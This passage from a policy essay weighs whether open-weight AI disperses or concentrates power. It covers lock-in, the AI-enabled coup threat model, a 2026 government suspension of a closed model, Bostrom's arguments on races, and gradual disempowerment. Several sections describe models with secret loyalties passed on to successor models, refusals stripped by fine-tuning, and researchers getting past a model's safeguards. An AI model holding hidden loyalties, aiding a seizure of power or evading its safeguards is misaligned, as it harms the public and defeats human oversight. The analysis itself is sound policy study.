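
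A framework could set a similar condition for ending a delay. A developer that used a new model to find thousands of flaws could publish the weights once owners had installed 90% of the fixes, rather than after a fixed number of months. In the earlier table, the quickest owners would reach that point in under four months and the middle group in about ten months. The slowest would take more than three years, and by then a rival would probably have published something equivalent.

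## Whether concentrated or dispersed AI power is harder to undo

A developer that withholds a model while computer owners install security fixes can still use the model itself. That may be reasonable for a few months if it makes computers safer. But if AI becomes a main source of economic and military strength, whoever keeps the best models could gain power over everyone else and refuse to give it up. Supporters of open weights fear this as much as their critics fear a weapon that anyone can download. Both sides say the harm they fear could never be undone.

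### Comparing the two fears on the same terms

The most important kind of lock-in here is a regime that lasts for centuries against its people's wishes and that they can hardly change. Dictatorships have tended to end because rulers die, heirs quarrel, armies lose wars, or enough soldiers and officials refuse to obey. AI could weaken most of these causes. Automated weapons can be built not to refuse orders, software can watch every citizen, and a system trained to carry out a ruler's wishes can keep doing so after the ruler dies.

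Nobody has measured how likely either danger is. There is no publicly known case of a published model causing a catastrophe, or of anyone using AI to take over a country. Coups without AI have been common, so some people clearly want to seize power.

Multiplying the loss per year by the number of years it lasts puts severity and recovery on one scale. If a regime has a 5% chance of falling each year, it lasts 20 years on average. If AI cuts that chance to 0.1%, the average rises to 1,000 years. The figures below are invented and give every year equal weight.

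| Outcome | Share of well-being lost each year | Average duration | Total loss, in good years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a published model until defences catch up | 2% | 10 years | 0.2 |
| A dictatorship that can fall in the usual ways | 20% | 20 years | 4 |
| A dictatorship that AI protects | 20% | 1,000 years | 200 |
| Extinction, with 10,000 years otherwise ahead | 100% | 10,000 years | 10,000 |

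Publishing a model that was certain to cause the attacks in the top row would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the AI-protected dictatorship by more than 0.1 percentage points. If publication instead added a 0.1% chance of extinction, the expected loss would be 10 good years, and publication would have to lower the chance of that dictatorship by more than 5 percentage points to be worthwhile. So a person who fears lock-in can reasonably accept a lot of ordinary crime in exchange for openness, but only a very small risk of extinction.

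The possibility of lock-in also weakens part of the case for waiting. Keeping a model closed preserves the option to release it later, but only the model's holder can make that choice. The public never gets the option if the holder uses the delay to entrench itself.

### The argument that open models disperse power

Microsoft and the other signatories of the July letter argue that competition lowers prices and keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". The letter's warning about "single points of failure" applies to power as well as safety, because a break-in, a change of owner or a government order can affect every customer of a closed model at once. If a thousand organisations hold their own copies, nobody can cut them all off with one decision.

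Elizabeth Seger, of the Tony Blair Institute, also takes this argument seriously, although she argued in a 2023 report with Dreksler and others that some coming models would be too risky to open-source. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports her view that preventing a mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models. She can hold both views because wanting most models to be open is compatible with withholding a few.

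Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, whereas a company sets the conditions for using a closed model. The essay suggests that if most work comes to depend on AI, the difference could be one of "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". Its author is nevertheless neutral on open weights and doubts that they can last in the long term.

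Someone who owns a copy of a model can use it without permission and change it, but owning a copy does not enable them to build a better one. Much of the dispute about dispersion is about how much that limit matters.

### How a small group could seize power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) of the research group Forethought, examines the most sudden kind of lock-in. Seizing a country has always required the help of many people, such as soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a few people might be able to seize power without them. The report considers heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies as possible plotters.

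It identifies three conditions that would make such a coup easier. Leaders might replace staff with AI systems that obey them instead of the law. Someone might secretly build a loyalty into a system that appears neutral, and the system might then pass it on to the models it helps develop. Or a small group might have exclusive access to abilities such as advanced hacking, weapons design and strategic planning.

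Open weights would help most against exclusive access, since other people could use similar abilities to detect or resist a plot. They would help less if the plotters had a newer model. Open models trail closed ones by about four months, which might be long enough for a coup if AI were improving very quickly. Plotters inside a leading company could also use an unannounced model.

Publishing a model may help expose secret loyalties, because outsiders can examine the weights. But nobody can yet reliably determine a model's intentions from its weights, and if inspectors miss a secret loyalty, every organisation that builds on the model may inherit it.

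Open weights could worsen the remaining problem, AI that obeys a leader personally. A developer that keeps its weights private can refuse to supply a general who wants software for arresting opponents, and it can train its model to refuse such orders. But a general with an open model can remove the refusals by fine-tuning it.

Davidson and his co-authors mostly recommend other precautions. They say developers should train models not to assist with coups, have them audited for hidden loyalties, and protect them from tampering. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person directs enough of it to take over. They also advise against merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. These measures would all disperse control without giving the public the weights.

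The scenario depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and today's systems can't do most of their work. A coup also has to succeed in the physical world, where soldiers can still destroy a data centre. But the precautions would be much harder to introduce once the armed forces relied on such systems.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Customers of a leading closed model lost access to it soon after its release in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to selected defenders. An export order then led the company to switch both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

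The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger. It also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and it asked for a transparent legal process for blocking unsafe models.

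The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got the models back the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from the commerce secretary setting out the conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for its present and future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to do so or if circumstances changed. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

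The order is good evidence that one government can withdraw a closed model from customers worldwide within hours. It would not have affected someone running Kimi K2.7 on their own machines. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". The Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, from am.ee, says that Britain's AI minister raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

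The interruption is weaker evidence of an irreversible danger. It lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so most customers could carry on with a slightly weaker one. A government that wanted to entrench itself could use the same power selectively and for much longer. The way access returned hinted at this, since some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, before foreign customers.

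People who fear misuse want developers to keep the power to switch off a model. If Fable 5 had really let amateurs attack power stations, the order would have stopped them that evening. But no one can guarantee that this power will only be used well, so much depends on who may use it, what evidence they need, and whether a court can overrule them.

### Why free weights need not mean equal power

Suppose a company has enough chips to run a million copies of a model, while a university can run ten. If the company publishes the weights, the university gets answers of the same quality, but the company can still do 100,000 times as much work. That difference matters little to a doctor who needs one good answer, but a great deal for tasks that depend on volume, such as searching millions of programs for flaws or watching a whole population.

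Building the next model takes even more computing power. The South Korean A.X K2 project planned for 512 advanced chips. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would take about 15 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which China's draft rules would require an export licence. The letter's signatories implicitly accept this problem by asking the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers.

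Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) argues that science and society need fully open-source models. Access to training data and code would help outsiders learn how to build a successor, but they would still need the chips to train it.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) uses "openness" mainly to mean publishing code and research, but much of its reasoning also applies to releasing weights. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, access to computing power and data decides who is ahead. Money buys computing power and governments can partly control it, so influence over the future would roughly follow existing wealth and political power. Some people might prefer this outcome to control by whichever laboratory happened to make a crucial discovery.

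The result changes if building the decisive system takes one last idea instead of more chips. In a simple example, one laboratory has 1,000 researchers and a hundred others have ten each. If all research is secret, each laboratory has to discover everything itself, which gives a large team an extra advantage. If a laboratory's chance of winning then grows with the square of its size, the big one wins 99% of the time. If research is public and any researcher is equally likely to add the last idea, the big laboratory's chance falls to 50%. Openness would then make it more likely that a team of ten builds the decisive system and gains control of the future.

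Bostrom did not know which ingredient would be scarce. The size of recent training runs suggests that it is computing power, although Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models despite China's shortage of chips. Computing power could still stop being the scarce ingredient if a breakthrough made it possible to train models with much less of it.

### Openness, races and too many centres of power

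Bostrom thinks openness would probably make it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, arguing that no small group could dominate if everyone had the power of AI. But Bostrom also expects openness to narrow the gap between competitors, which could make the final stage of development more dangerous.

He imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build once the rest of a system works. A developer with an eight-month lead can build it and remain ahead, but one with a four-month lead would finish two months behind a less careful rival. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system slower or less capable. Having more developers near the front makes it more likely that at least one will skip the safeguards.

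Publishing weights adds to this pressure only to the extent that it brings rivals closer than they would otherwise be. If several closed developers are already within a few months of each other, the leader can't pause for six months without losing its lead, even if nobody publishes weights. Openness would do more damage if one developer were well ahead and willing to use its lead for safety, but that developer would also be the most able to monopolise AI.

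Bostrom gives two reasons to doubt some people's hope that many AI systems in different hands will keep each other in check. First, systems that balance each other might not protect people, just as competition among modern humans did not protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. Second, if many systems are slight modifications of one open model, they may all have the same flaw.

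He also points out that dispersion can be hard to undo. He uses "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which could be a dictatorship or a democratic arrangement among nations. Openness makes either less likely. Without such coordination, nobody may be able to prevent the release of an engineered organism that is cheap to make and ruinous to defend against. Nobody could stop owners of AI workers with feelings from multiplying them until the workers' lives were miserable, either, because the business could move to a country that allowed it. Once thousands of independent groups have such technology, persuading them all to accept limits may be as hard as overthrowing a dictator.

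Astral Codex Ten argues that if the big companies learn to control their systems, the danger of an open model taking over will be limited, because the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the open ones. But that lead also makes those companies more powerful than everyone who relies on open models.

### Authoritarian governments and dependence on Chinese models

In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei said his main fear was that an authoritarian government would use AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people far more deeply than is possible now. He thought open weights were irrelevant to this danger because such a government could keep its best model secret.

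That argument is persuasive about China, which can build its own models, but less so about a small dictatorship that can't. Such a government could use a downloaded model to read private messages at scale, and no supplier could refuse or cut it off. It might find a willing supplier even without open weights, so they probably make the biggest difference to regimes that reputable companies shun and that can't afford a custom system. The same model could help journalists and opposition groups, though the government will usually have more chips.

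Amodei's remedy, keeping the best chips out of China, also concentrates power, because it helps the United States and a handful of American companies stay ahead. An American may see this as protection against lock-in, while an Indian or a European may see two foreign governments that could each deny them the technology. An editorial in Hindustan Times argues that open models break a dependence that lets one government "switch off national capability overnight".

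At present, however, escaping dependence on American companies often means depending on Chinese ones. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (2026), gives a timeline of key open-weight models. The 2023 models on it came from America's Meta and France's Mistral, while all four 2026 models came from two Chinese companies, Z.AI and Moonshot. The timeline leaves out many smaller models. Tech Policy Press describes a contest in which America is betting on control and China on diffusion, and in which the country whose technology is most widely adopted may shape AI's future.

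Dependence on an open model is milder in one respect, because Beijing can't switch off a copy of K3 running in an Indian hospital the way Washington in effect switched off Fable 5. But China's draft export controls would let Beijing stop the supply of new models. If the best models kept improving, a hospital with a frozen copy would fall further behind every year. The old model could still be acceptable for summarising patient notes, but relying on it to defend a network against attackers with newer models could be disastrous.

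Private companies can also stop releasing open models. Of the 96 models that RedMonk (2026) tracks, 51% are open in some way, but developers often change course. OpenAI published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed, then published gpt-oss in 2025. Meta promised to open Muse Spark but had not done so by early September. A country that wants lasting independence therefore needs permission to download models, as well as the people and chips to improve them if new releases stop.

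### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments, companies and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work, people's wishes will have less influence, even if every AI system does what its owner intended.

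A government that gets most of its revenue by taxing wages has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if most of its revenue came from a few automated companies instead. Similarly, rulers of some states that live on oil money can already ignore the public for longer. The economy and politics would also affect each other. Companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on lobbying, and the resulting laws could make it easier to replace more workers.

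Recovery would be difficult because people would have lost the means they now use to force change. A strike does nothing if machines do the work, and soldiers can't refuse to fire on a crowd if machines have replaced them. There would also be no single day when everyone could see that something had gone wrong.

Dispersing AI would not prevent this. A thousand competing companies might replace their workers faster than one monopoly, because each would fear that its rivals would do it first. Owning a model might help people keep some independence, but it would earn them little if everyone else had the same one. Most of the income would go to people who owned something scarce, such as chips, land or energy.

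Kulveit and his co-authors describe a possible course of events, supported mostly by historical comparison. Norway is rich in oil and still a democracy, so it matters what institutions a country has before the money arrives. Voters could tax automated companies and share the proceeds if they did so while their votes still decided who governed. Laws on ownership, taxation and the use of AI in government would probably reduce this danger more than any rule on releasing weights.

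### Arrangements between open release and monopoly

Several competing closed providers would protect customers against some failures without releasing dangerous weights to the public. If each of three providers had an independent 5% chance of cutting off a customer in a given year, the chance that all three did so would be about 1 in 8,000. But if there were also a 5% chance that one government would order all three to do it, the customer would be hardly safer than with one provider. In June 2026, the American government restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Customers therefore need providers under different governments, or an open model in reserve that is good enough for essential work.

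Releasing a model's weights does not give people the chips they need to run or improve it. A government or a group of countries could address this shortage by buying chips and letting universities, small companies and hospitals use them. This could disperse power more than releasing another open model would, but it would also give an official power over who gets the chips. An independent body with published rules would be harder for a ruling party to abuse than a ministry. Smaller countries would probably have to share the cost.

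*Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered release that would also give some outsiders access to powerful models. This would help against a concentration of power only if those outsiders included people whose job is to check the powerful, such as courts, legislatures and election officials. If only the developer's trusted partners had access, control would stay about as concentrated as before. Bostrom favours a related kind of partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. That would make a secret plot harder without helping rivals catch up, but it relies on the developer being honest with its supervisors.

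These arrangements are easier to adjust than either extreme. A government can add providers, change who gets public chips or widen a tier if power is becoming too concentrated, and narrow it if a model proves dangerous. The arrangements depend on governments accepting limits on themselves, so they are most useful if countries set them up before AI becomes decisive.

### Evidence that openness disperses power

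The number of independent organisations that run capable models on chips they control would be better evidence of dispersed power than the number of downloads, since the same few companies might still run most of the downloaded copies. If open models' share of use keeps rising while three cloud companies host nearly all of that use, users will have more models to choose from but will still depend heavily on the companies that own the chips.

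Researchers could also use the June suspension as a test, by comparing organisations that had a working open model when Fable 5 became unavailable with similar ones that did not. If the first group carried on with important work that the others had to stop, having their own copies made them more independent. If nearly everyone moved to another closed model, competition among closed providers was enough on that occasion. A longer suspension covering all the leading American models would be a harder test.

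It would also help to count how many developers can build strong new models. On Lambert's timeline, the key open-weight models came from two developers in 2023, six in 2025 and two in the first eight months of 2026. The list is too short and selective to establish a trend, but it shows no lasting increase. The letter's view would gain strong support if universities, smaller countries and new companies used published models to reach the frontier, and would be weakened if they always stayed behind the owners of the largest data centres.

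For political power, the most relevant comparison is between governments and the people who hold them to account. Open models would disperse power if courts, journalists and opposition parties used them to uncover abuses they could not have found with closed services. If police and security agencies gained much more from the same models, openness would concentrate power within a country even while it weakened the leading AI companies. Researchers could look for both effects now in countries where people already rely on Chinese open models, well before any government has AI capable of replacing its soldiers.
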